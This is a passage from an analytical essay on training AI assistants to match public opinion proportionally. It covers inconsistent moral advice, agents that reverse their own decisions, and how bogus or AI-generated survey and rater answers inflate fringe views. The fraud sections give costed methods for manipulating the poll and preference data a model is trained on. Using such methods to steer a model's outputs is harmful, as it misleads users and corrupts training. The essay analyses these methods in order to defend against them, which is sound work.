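The results are even worse when the questions are linked. Suppose the developer applies the rule to each user's questions in turn, and the assistant tells a user that killing an animal for food is wrong. That answer matches the view of half the public, so the next answer has to match the view of the other half, and the assistant says that paying somebody to kill the animal is fine. Separate random draws give half of all users a combination of views that nobody holds, but the rule gives such a combination to every user who asks both questions.

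This isn't a flaw in the uses Peters proposes for the rule, which are merging the outputs of several models, training on the judgements of raters who disagree, and automating large numbers of group decisions. In one of his examples, 60% of raters dislike emojis and 40% enjoy them, so the rule would recommend emojis for about 40% of prompts. Varying the use of emojis between replies doesn't make them contradict each other, whereas varying the moral verdict can.

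Peters notices a conflict between proportionality and coherence when several models vote on a text piece by piece. A model with a small weight can begin a sentence expressing its view and lose the vote halfway through. After losing several votes in a row, it may also stop voting for that view, because the new text would clash with what came before. The text may then stay coherent but contain less of the minority view than the model's weight should give it.

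### What inconsistent advice does to people

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on this subject. In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, the researchers asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, wording the question several ways and starting a new conversation each time. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, and the researchers kept three answers on each side.

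They then recruited 1,851 US residents, who each read one of the six answers and judged one of two dilemmas. In the first, the only way to save five people from a runaway trolley is to switch it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the second, the only way to save them is to push a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. They attributed the answer to ChatGPT in half of the conditions and to an unnamed moral adviser in the other half. They analyzed only the 767 people who correctly identified both their adviser and its advice.

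In both dilemmas, people judged the sacrifice more acceptable after reading an argument for it, and knowing that the argument came from a chatbot made almost no difference. In the bridge dilemma, the advice could change the majority judgement. Yet 80% said they would have judged the same way without the advice. Their guesses about how they would have judged still followed the advice they had read, so Krügel and colleagues conclude that people underestimated its influence.

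Dropping more than half of the participants may have inflated the effect, if people who remember advice are also the ones it persuades. Every participant read some advice, so the experiment can't show what people would have thought without it.

Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, ran a similar experiment in Japan with 1,814 people and compared them with 111 others who received no advice. Advice changed judgements about switching the trolley, on which people without advice were almost evenly divided. It had no significant effect on the bridge dilemma, where only 22.5% of people without advice approved of the sacrifice. Advice also affected some non-moral choices, such as whether to pick a male or a female surgeon. Two dilemmas are too few to establish a general rule, but if advice influences people most when opinion is evenly split,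 its influence is greatest on the questions where proportional sampling gives the most varied answers.

Each participant read a single answer, so despite their titles, neither experiment tested what happens when one person receives contradictory advice. They do show that an answer can persuade its reader even when the model could easily have given the opposite one. That counts against stored draws as well as fresh ones. A user with a stored draw never sees the assistant contradict itself, which would be the most obvious clue that the answer was picked by chance. The style of the replies may not provide a clue either. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that models' moral explanations sounded about equally sophisticated across six dilemmas, while people's varied much more.

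Some studies have shown people inconsistent AI answers, though not on moral questions. Lee and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, gave 252 people one or more AI-written passages in reply to a factual query. When the passages disagreed, people thought less of the AI's abilities but understood the information better. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, showed 19 people, nearly all graduate students, a single GPT-4 answer to a question and, separately, two sets of ten answers to the same question. They found no statistically significant effect on trust. In interviews, some participants treated agreement between the ten answers as a sign of reliability, while one thought varied answers showed how much the system knew.

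If these results carry over to moral advice, users who notice contradictions may trust the assistant less and think harder, which is probably good for them. But participants saw the conflicting answers side by side. Someone who asks in March and again in June about eating meat may not remember the first answer well enough to notice the contradiction.

### When the model acts for the user

Inconsistency does more damage when a model acts for somebody over a long task than when it only answers questions, because the model may act on two contradictory answers before the user can choose between them.

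Suppose an agent organises a wedding dinner, and the question of meat comes up five times, from booking the caterer to ordering the food. If the agent draws a fresh answer each time, the chance that all five agree is only 8%. Otherwise, it might book a barbecue restaurant and then refuse to order meat.

Suppose 60% of the public sees nothing wrong with owning shares in arms manufacturers and 40% does. Each month, an agent managing £10,000 of somebody's savings draws a new answer in proportion to these views and buys or sells such shares to match. On average, it will reverse itself nearly six times a year, so the portfolio won't consistently follow anyone's principles. If each reversal costs £50 in fees, the owner will lose roughly £290 a year.

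Drawing a new view at each step of a long task does the most damage when later steps depend on earlier ones. An agent that suggests a recipe each week can follow a different view each time without harm, because no recipe depends on the ones before it.

Peters suggests that when agents take high-stakes actions, models tuned to different ethical frameworks could vote on the ethical questions, each with a proportional share of influence. That might work for unrelated decisions. But if decisions are linked, a rule that compensates whichever model lost the last vote could make the agent undo its own work. To avoid this, the models would have to vote once on a plan for the whole task.

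Drawing once per task would stop the agent from trading back and forth, but it would leave the owner of the savings with a 40% chance of an investment policy based on an objection they may not share. That policy could stay in place for years without the owner learning that a random draw chose it. The agent can avoid this by asking the owner about arms shares before it starts. If it has to act before the owner can reply, what the owner has already said about a similar investment is a better guide than a draw from public opinion.

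## Whether proportionality rewards inflated support for fringe views

Proportional sampling relies on an estimate of public opinion, and surveys are least reliable for fringe views, meaning answers that a few per cent of people or fewer support. If fraud, carelessness or anything else raises a view's measured support, the assistant gives that view in more of its replies. Even when the support is real, some users get a fringe view as their whole reply, where another design would mention it briefly or leave it out.

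Suppose that users ask whether people should need a state licence to have children, and that the public's true opinion is 99% no and 1% yes.

### A whole reply for one user in a hundred

If a million users ask, about 10,000 will read only a case for licensing parents. An assistant that always gave the majority's answer would never make that case. If an assistant instead divided each 100-word reply in proportion to opinion, it would have one word for licensing, so in practice it would leave the idea out or mention it in passing.

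A view held by one person in 100 gets a million words in total, whether it fills 10,000 replies of 100 words or gets one word in each of a million replies. Sampling gives all those words to a few readers, who get no hint that 99 people in 100 disagree.

A supporter can answer that a view held by 1% of the public should get 1% of the replies. But users could still read fringe views fairly often. If a question has ten answers with 1% support each, one user in ten reads a fringe view. A user who asks 100 questions, each with a single fringe answer at 1%, has about a 63% chance of reading at least one of those answers. How much this matters depends on the view. An argument for licensing parents is fairly harmless, while a call for political violence is something a reasonableness window is meant to remove.

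If a fringe view's support is real, the objection is again about the user who happens to be given that view, and a sentence saying how few people hold it would largely answer the objection. Inflated support is more serious, because then the replies don't match public opinion even across all users.

### How a few careless answers triple a view's share

Some people complete surveys as fast as they can for the reward and make no effort to answer truthfully. Pollsters call them bogus respondents. Suppose they make up 4% of a survey on licensing parents, and half of them happen to choose "yes". Measured support is then

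0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 50% = 2.96%

An assistant that matches the survey gives about 29,600 replies in a million in favour of licensing when it should give 10,000, so two thirds of those replies represent no real supporters.

If a share b of respondents are bogus and a share q of those bogus respondents choose an answer with true support s, the survey's estimate of support for that answer is off by b × (q − s). With b at 4% and q at 50%, the error depends heavily on the answer's true support.

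| True support | Measured support | Change in the answer's share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.96% | up 196% |
| 10% | 11.6% | up 16% |
| 30% | 30.8% | up 3% |
| 60% | 59.6% | down 1% |

This error matters little to pollsters when it is the difference between 60% and 59.6% approval, but for a fringe view it is much larger than the real support.

Nobody in the example was trying to promote licensing, and someone who was could inflate its support more effectively. In a poll of 1,000 people, ten of whom really favour licensing, 20 extra fake answers raise its share from 1% to 2.9% (30 out of 1,020). Each fake answer adds nearly 1,000 replies favouring licensing per million, starting with the first.

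### The same fraud under majority rule

If the assistant always gives the most popular answer, the fake answers have no effect here. They raise support for licensing from 1% to 2.96% of the survey, but "no" is still the most popular answer, so all one million users read "no".

Near a tie, however, fake answers have less effect under proportional sampling. If a poll of 1,000 people splits 505 to 495 on another question, eleven fake answers put the losing side ahead by 506 to 505, and a model that always gives the majority answer switches all million replies. Under proportional sampling, the same eleven answers raise that side's share from 49.5% to 50.05%, a change of about 5,500 replies.

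Real polls are often this close. Euronews (2025) reported that researcher S. J. Westwood had calculated that 10 to 52 fake AI responses would have changed the predicted winner in seven leading national polls in the last week before the 2024 US presidential election. Each response would have cost as little as five cents.

So majority rule is easy to manipulate on evenly divided questions and very hard to manipulate on others, whereas proportional sampling lets a fraudster gain a small share of the replies on any question. The replies also differ in quality, because flipping a near-tie produces an answer that almost half the public holds, while the extra replies on licensing express a view that 99 people in 100 reject.

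A design that reports public opinion would also pass on the survey's error, so every user would read that about 3% of people favour licensing when the true figure is 1%. But either figure would show users that nearly everybody is against it.

### What the theorems protect against

Proportional sampling has a strong formal defence against manipulation, given certain assumptions. It is based on a voting rule called random dictatorship. In "Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance" (1977), the philosopher Allan Gibbard studied rules that use people's rankings to set the odds of a lottery. He proved that with at least three options, random dictatorship is the only kind of rule that gives voters nothing to gain by misreporting their rankings and never picks an option when there is another that everyone prefers.

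Standard RLHF offers no such protection. Without its penalty for straying from the starting model, it picks the answer with the most points under the Borda count. An example from Kim and colleagues shows how people can exploit this. Here it is with the earlier question of where a government should spend extra money:

| Share of people | True ranking |
|---|---|
| 30% | Hospitals, schools, police |
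| 45% | Schools, hospitals, police |
| 25% | Police, hospitals, schools |

Per 100 people, hospitals get 130 points, schools 120 and police 50, so the model always answers "hospitals". If the people who favour schools pretend to like hospitals least, hospitals fall to 85 points, police rise to 95 and schools stay at 120, so the model always answers "schools". Under random dictatorship, schools would get 45% of the replies with or without the lie. The maximal lottery can be manipulated in the same way. Kim and colleagues construct a case in which a third of the population gets nearly all the replies by misreporting how it ranks the other two answers.

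They propose a limit on what a whole group can gain in this way, which they call population-bounded manipulability. Let wₖ be the share of people whose favourite is answer yₖ. However those people change their rankings, the probability of yₖ must stay at or below

γ₁wₖ + γ₂, where γ₁ > 0 and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1.

Random dictatorship meets this limit with γ₁ = 1 and γ₂ = 0, so supporters of licensing could never get more than their 1%. The method that Kim and colleagues built for ordinary comparison data has a much weaker guarantee, with both numbers at ½. For a group of 1%, that allows up to 50.5% of the replies. They also give a tighter bound,

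uₖ / (uₖ + 1 − wₖ)

where uₖ is the answer's support in its worst head-to-head contest. With only two answers, uₖ equals wₖ and the bound is 1%. With more answers, a view might be the favourite of 1% of people and still get 30% in its worst contest, and the bound is then 23%.

In their film-recommendation test, one group raised the probability of its favourite by misreporting its preferences. The gain was 6.1 percentage points on average under RLHF and 1.2 points under Nash learning. Under their own method, at a setting that leans slightly towards the majority, it was less than 0.1 points.

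None of this covers fake respondents. Gibbard compares what a voter gets by lying and by telling the truth, with the list of voters fixed. Kim and colleagues let a group change its own rankings but not add members. Somebody who answers a survey of 1,000 people once controls 0.1% of the replies. If they answer through 20 accounts, they control about 2%, and each account can report their favourite honestly. The cap doesn't help, because a developer would have to calculate it from the contaminated survey. An assistant that gives licensing 2.96% of its replies would then appear to comply with the cap exactly.

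The theorems also assume that voters care about the result. A bogus respondent who wants the reward doesn't care what an assistant says about licensing parents, so a rule that stops people from gaining influence by lying gives that respondent no reason to read the question.

Voting also differs from polling because Gibbard's voters report which outcome they want, while survey respondents are asked what they believe. Someone who thinks licensing is a terrible idea, but would enjoy making an assistant defend it, can make that more likely by answering "yes". This is a sincere vote in Gibbard's sense, but it is a lie about what the person believes, and proportional sampling rewards it.

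### When the raters have an agenda

Real people can also manipulate a model trained on comparisons of replies instead of on polls. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens when raters try to steer the trained model towards their own preferences. It proves that raters can gain by misreporting under two methods designed for raters who disagree. For one of these methods, it constructs a worst case in which a single rater ruins the result for everyone else by exaggerating a preference about a feature of the replies that no rater actually cares about. The paper doesn't measure how often raters misreport in practice.

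Ruling out manipulation completely can sacrifice much of the benefit to raters. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method under which honesty is always best achieves at most 1/k of the greatest possible total benefit, where k is the number of raters. Suppose each of ten raters has a favourite answer that the other nine find useless, but all ten like a certain compromise nearly as much as their favourite. Random dictatorship, which uses the favourite answer of a randomly chosen rater, never picks the compromise, so it delivers about a tenth of the available benefit.

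Their own proposal accepts a small incentive to lie in exchange for a better result. It estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median for each feature of the replies. If nine raters give a feature a weight of 1 and a tenth claims a weight of 100, the average rises to 10.9 but the median stays at 1. The proposal is also cautious about whatever the data leave uncertain. Under some restrictive assumptions, a rater's possible gain from lying shrinks as each rater supplies more comparisons, and the policy approaches the best one as both the number of comparisons per rater and the number of raters grow.

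A median resists manipulation because it ignores how far the minority's views are from the majority's, but this also makes it unsuitable for a proportional assistant. If 70 people in 100 want a weight of 1 and 30 want a weight of 5, the median is 1, just as it would be if all 100 wanted 1. Proportional sampling has to respond to every small group, so it also responds to fake ones. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of voting rules that developers train from data, still lists robustness to strategic manipulation as an unsolved problem.

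### How common bogus answers are

The 4% in the licensing example is realistic for opt-in polls, a common type in which anyone can sign up to take surveys. Pew Research Center (2020) found that about 4% to 7% of respondents from widely used opt-in sources were bogus, and that they tended to pick positive answers instead of answering at random. The full report, *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (Pew Research Center, 2020), describes people who wrote things like "Great product" whatever the question, as though they were doing market research.

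If bogus respondents tend to say "yes", the wording of a question can affect which fringe views benefit most. If 80% of them say yes to everything, measured support for licensing is 4.16%. If the pollster instead asks whether people should be free to have children without a licence, the fringe answer becomes "no" and its measured support is 1.76%. Asking half the sample each version cancels the effect of this tendency, but average support for licensing is again 2.96%, because the bogus answers still split evenly on a question where the public doesn't.

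Bogus answers distort results for some groups more than others. According to Pew Research Center, bogus respondents disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic, and in a 2023 study the errors for those groups were on average nearly twice as large as for the whole population. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) describes how an opt-in poll by The Economist and YouGov made international news by reporting that one in five young Americans thinks the Holocaust is a myth. The figure was almost certainly wrong. A sensible developer would never sample answers to a factual question like this, but bogus answers can also distort polls on moral questions. An assistant that matched each user's age group would be more exposed to these errors than one that matched the whole country.

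Reweighting a sample to match the public can further inflate support for fringe views. If respondents who say they are under 30 make up 5% of a sample, but people under 30 make up 15% of the population, the pollster counts each of those respondents three times, including the ones who gave a false age and didn't answer seriously.

AI has made fake survey answers cheaper to produce. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 tests for telling AI agents from people and kept the five that worked best. Only 2.4% of the 211 people who took the survey in person failed any of the five. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a service that draws on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some who failed may have been people who looked up answers or pasted in text, and the samples were small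 (76 to 205 respondents per platform).

The suspect answers raised the average rating of how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. Participants who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 among those who passed. The average for all participants on the Mechanical Turk service was 2.33, compared with 0.86 for people tested in person. When the researchers dropped the suspect answers, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, and its difference from the in-person average was no longer statistically significant. Using AI to complete surveys had corrupted the raw data, so an assistant trained to match that data would have been too tolerant of the practice.

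Mechanical Turk matters here because AI developers have used it to recruit people to judge models' outputs. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the sources of raters for earlier projects, along with contractors such as Upwork and Scale AI. Mechanical Turk stopped taking new customers at the end of July 2026, so its failure rate may be a poor guide to the places where developers will find raters from now on.

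Zhang and colleagues doubt that many agents escaped detection by their tests. One agent, whose designer knew the tests in advance, went undetected, but it cost $6.23 per survey to run and the survey paid $1. This is reassuring only if fraudsters are after money, since someone who wanted to promote a view could treat the loss as an advertising expense. At that price, 20 fake answers in a poll of 1,000 would cost about $125. Under proportional sampling, they would cause the view to appear in nearly 20,000 of every million replies.

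Real people may also be using AI to answer surveys. In a pilot study described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants from Prolific copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. This doesn't prove that they used AI, and the tests by Zhang and colleagues weren't designed to catch people who only get help from it. But if some respondents ask an AI assistant what to think, a survey partly measures the assistant's existing answers.

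### Why probability samples are safer

In a probability sample, the pollster picks the respondents. According to Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on AI and polling, the center recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random from a list of nearly all those in the country and writing to people by post. Nobody can volunteer or open a second account. Members take fewer than two surveys a month and earn about $11 for each, so somebody who used an AI to answer them could make roughly $22 a month. The same person could in theory make $30,000 with a handful of fake accounts on opt-in sites.

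Pew concedes that opt-in polls can be about as accurate as probability polls at measuring what all adults think about a common subject, such as the president's performance. They are inaccurate for young adults and for anything rare, including belief in conspiracy theories and support for political violence. Proportional sampling most needs accurate figures on those questions.

A probability sample still has errors, but they go in both directions and shrink as the sample grows. If 1% of the public favours licensing parents, a sample of 1,000 will usually contain 4 to 16 supporters, so the assistant might give the view 4,000 to 16,000 replies in a million. A sample of 10,000 would usually be within 0.2 percentage points of the true figure. The 1.96 points that bogus respondents add to an opt-in poll stay the same however many people take part.

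Cost is the main drawback. Pew says that recruiting people by post and letting them answer by web or phone makes its surveys more expensive. A developer could fund such surveys for a few hundred contested questions, but hardly for the tens of thousands of comparisons used in training. Asking a language model to estimate opinion would be cheaper, but Pew reports that these estimates tend to understate how much people disagree, which would reduce the measured share of real fringe views along with fake ones.

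### Filters and their side effects

Developers who have to use opt-in data can try to remove bogus respondents. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) tested three ways to do this on a November 2024 survey. Trap questions and an automated screening service each improved the data somewhat, but checking respondents against voter records didn't reduce the error.

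Subtracting the expected error afterwards is no easier, because the uncertainty about the bogus answers is larger than the support the developer wants to measure. If a developer knows that 4% of respondents are bogus and that half of them say "yes", it can recover the true figure, (2.96 − 2) / 0.96 = 1%. But if it wrongly assumes 7%, the top of Pew's range, the same formula gives −0.6% support for licensing.

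A simpler idea is to drop every answer below a minimum share. With a 5% minimum, careless answering alone could no longer get licensing into the replies. A 2% minimum would backfire, because the inflated share of 2.96% is above it. Bogus answers would then give the view 29,600 replies per million when it should have none.

With any minimum level of support, a single fake answer can take a view from no replies to its full share. In the poll of 1,000 people with ten real supporters of licensing, ten fake answers have no effect if the minimum is 2%. An eleventh raises support to 21 out of 1,011, which gives the view about 20,800 replies per million. If the minimum is 5%, a fraudster needs 43 fake answers and gets about 50,800 replies per million. A higher minimum therefore makes fraud harder but increases the number of replies gained when it succeeds.

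People can also use the 5% minimum share to exclude views they oppose. If 52 people in a poll of 1,000 hold a view, its share is 5.2% and the model still expresses it. Adding 41 fake poll responses for other views lowers that share to just under 5%, and the model stops expressing the view entirely. Without a minimum share, the same fraud would have removed the view from about 2,000 replies in a million.

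A developer could avoid the abrupt cutoff by lowering the sampling temperature, which shrinks small shares gradually. At a temperature of 0.5, a view with 1% support gets about 100 replies per million, and one with 2.96% gets about 930. The bogus answers then gain the view about 830 replies per million, compared with 19,600 under proportional sampling. But a lower temperature also underrepresents views that minorities sincerely hold. The answer that eating meat is "always" wrong, which a tenth of the public gives, would make up only 2% of the replies.

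Halpern and colleagues offer a more sophisticated filter for their ensembles, in which several reward models each stand for one outlook. They give each reward function a disagreement score, Φ, which is the chance that it and a randomly chosen rater prefer different replies. Let Φ_min be the lowest score that any reward function could achieve and ε the ensemble's calibration error. A reward function counts as an outlier if

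Φ > β × Φ_min + (β + 1) × √ε

where the developer chooses β, which must be at least 2. Halpern and colleagues prove that outliers carry at most 1/(β − 1) of the total weight, and that a developer can remove them and end up with a calibration error of at most (√ε + 1/(β − 1))².

If the ensemble starts out perfectly calibrated and β is 11, the outliers have at most 10% of the weight, and removing them causes an error equivalent to missing each share by at most ten percentage points. Real ensembles are less accurate, and the guarantee weakens quickly as the initial error grows. With an initial error of 0.01, setting β to 11 puts the threshold above 1, so no reward function can count as an outlier. Setting β to 5 lowers the threshold, though it is still at least 0.6, and the guarantee then allows misses equivalent to 35 points. These are worst cases, and the actual error may be far smaller.

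The filter is also poorly suited to catching fraud, because Halpern and colleagues designed it to remove reward functions that might endorse behaviour most raters would reject. The score averages over all prompts, so a reward function that differs from the majority only on licensing parents gets an ordinary score and stays in. One that reflects the sincere views of a small religious community may be removed, because it differs from the majority on hundreds of questions. The filter also compares each reward function with the ensemble's own predictions, so any fake ratings in the training data have already influenced what counts as normal.

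All these filters screen answers by how unusual they are, or respondents by how they behave. A probability sample controls who can answer, so it can preserve a view that 1% of people really hold while excluding most of the people who would inflate its support.

### An illustration of feedback

Errors could also build up if an assistant's replies change people's minds and the developer then surveys those people again. The following numbers are invented to show how.

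In each round, the developer surveys the public, and the assistant matches the result. Everybody then asks whether parents should need a licence, and a tenth of those who read an answer they disagree with adopt it. Let s be true support for licensing and m the share of replies in favour. The change in true support is

0.1 × [(1 − s) × m − s × (1 − m)] = 0.1 × (m − s)

If the survey is accurate, m equals s and support stays the same, which is why proportional sampling looked neutral in the earlier argument about scale. But if the survey always overstates support by two percentage points, support grows by 0.2 points in every round.

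| Round | True support | Measured support | Replies per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 30,000 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 3.2% | 32,000 |
| 6 | 2.0% | 4.0% | 40,000 |
| 11 | 3.0% | 5.0% | 50,000 |
| 26 | 6.0% | 8.0% | 80,000 |

By round 11, true support has tripled without anybody offering a better argument. A perfectly accurate survey would then find 3% support, all of it sincere, and the developer could not tell from the result that the growth began with careless clicking.

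People who copy their survey answers from the assistant would add to the error. If a fifth of respondents did this, and the survey's own error still added two points, the measured figure would settle 2.5 points above the true level of support even if nobody's opinion changed.

If a fifth of the extra support wore off in each round, as friends and newspapers argued the other way, support for licensing would level off at 2%, double its starting point. Always giving the majority's answer would push opinion in the opposite direction. If a tenth of the remaining supporters switched in each round, support would fall from 1% to about 0.35% after ten rounds, however accurate the survey was.

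The error does damage because it is the same in every round. If the developer surveyed a new probability sample of 1,000 people each round, some surveys would overestimate support and others would underestimate it. After ten rounds, true support would typically have moved by about 0.1 points, compared with two points in the table.
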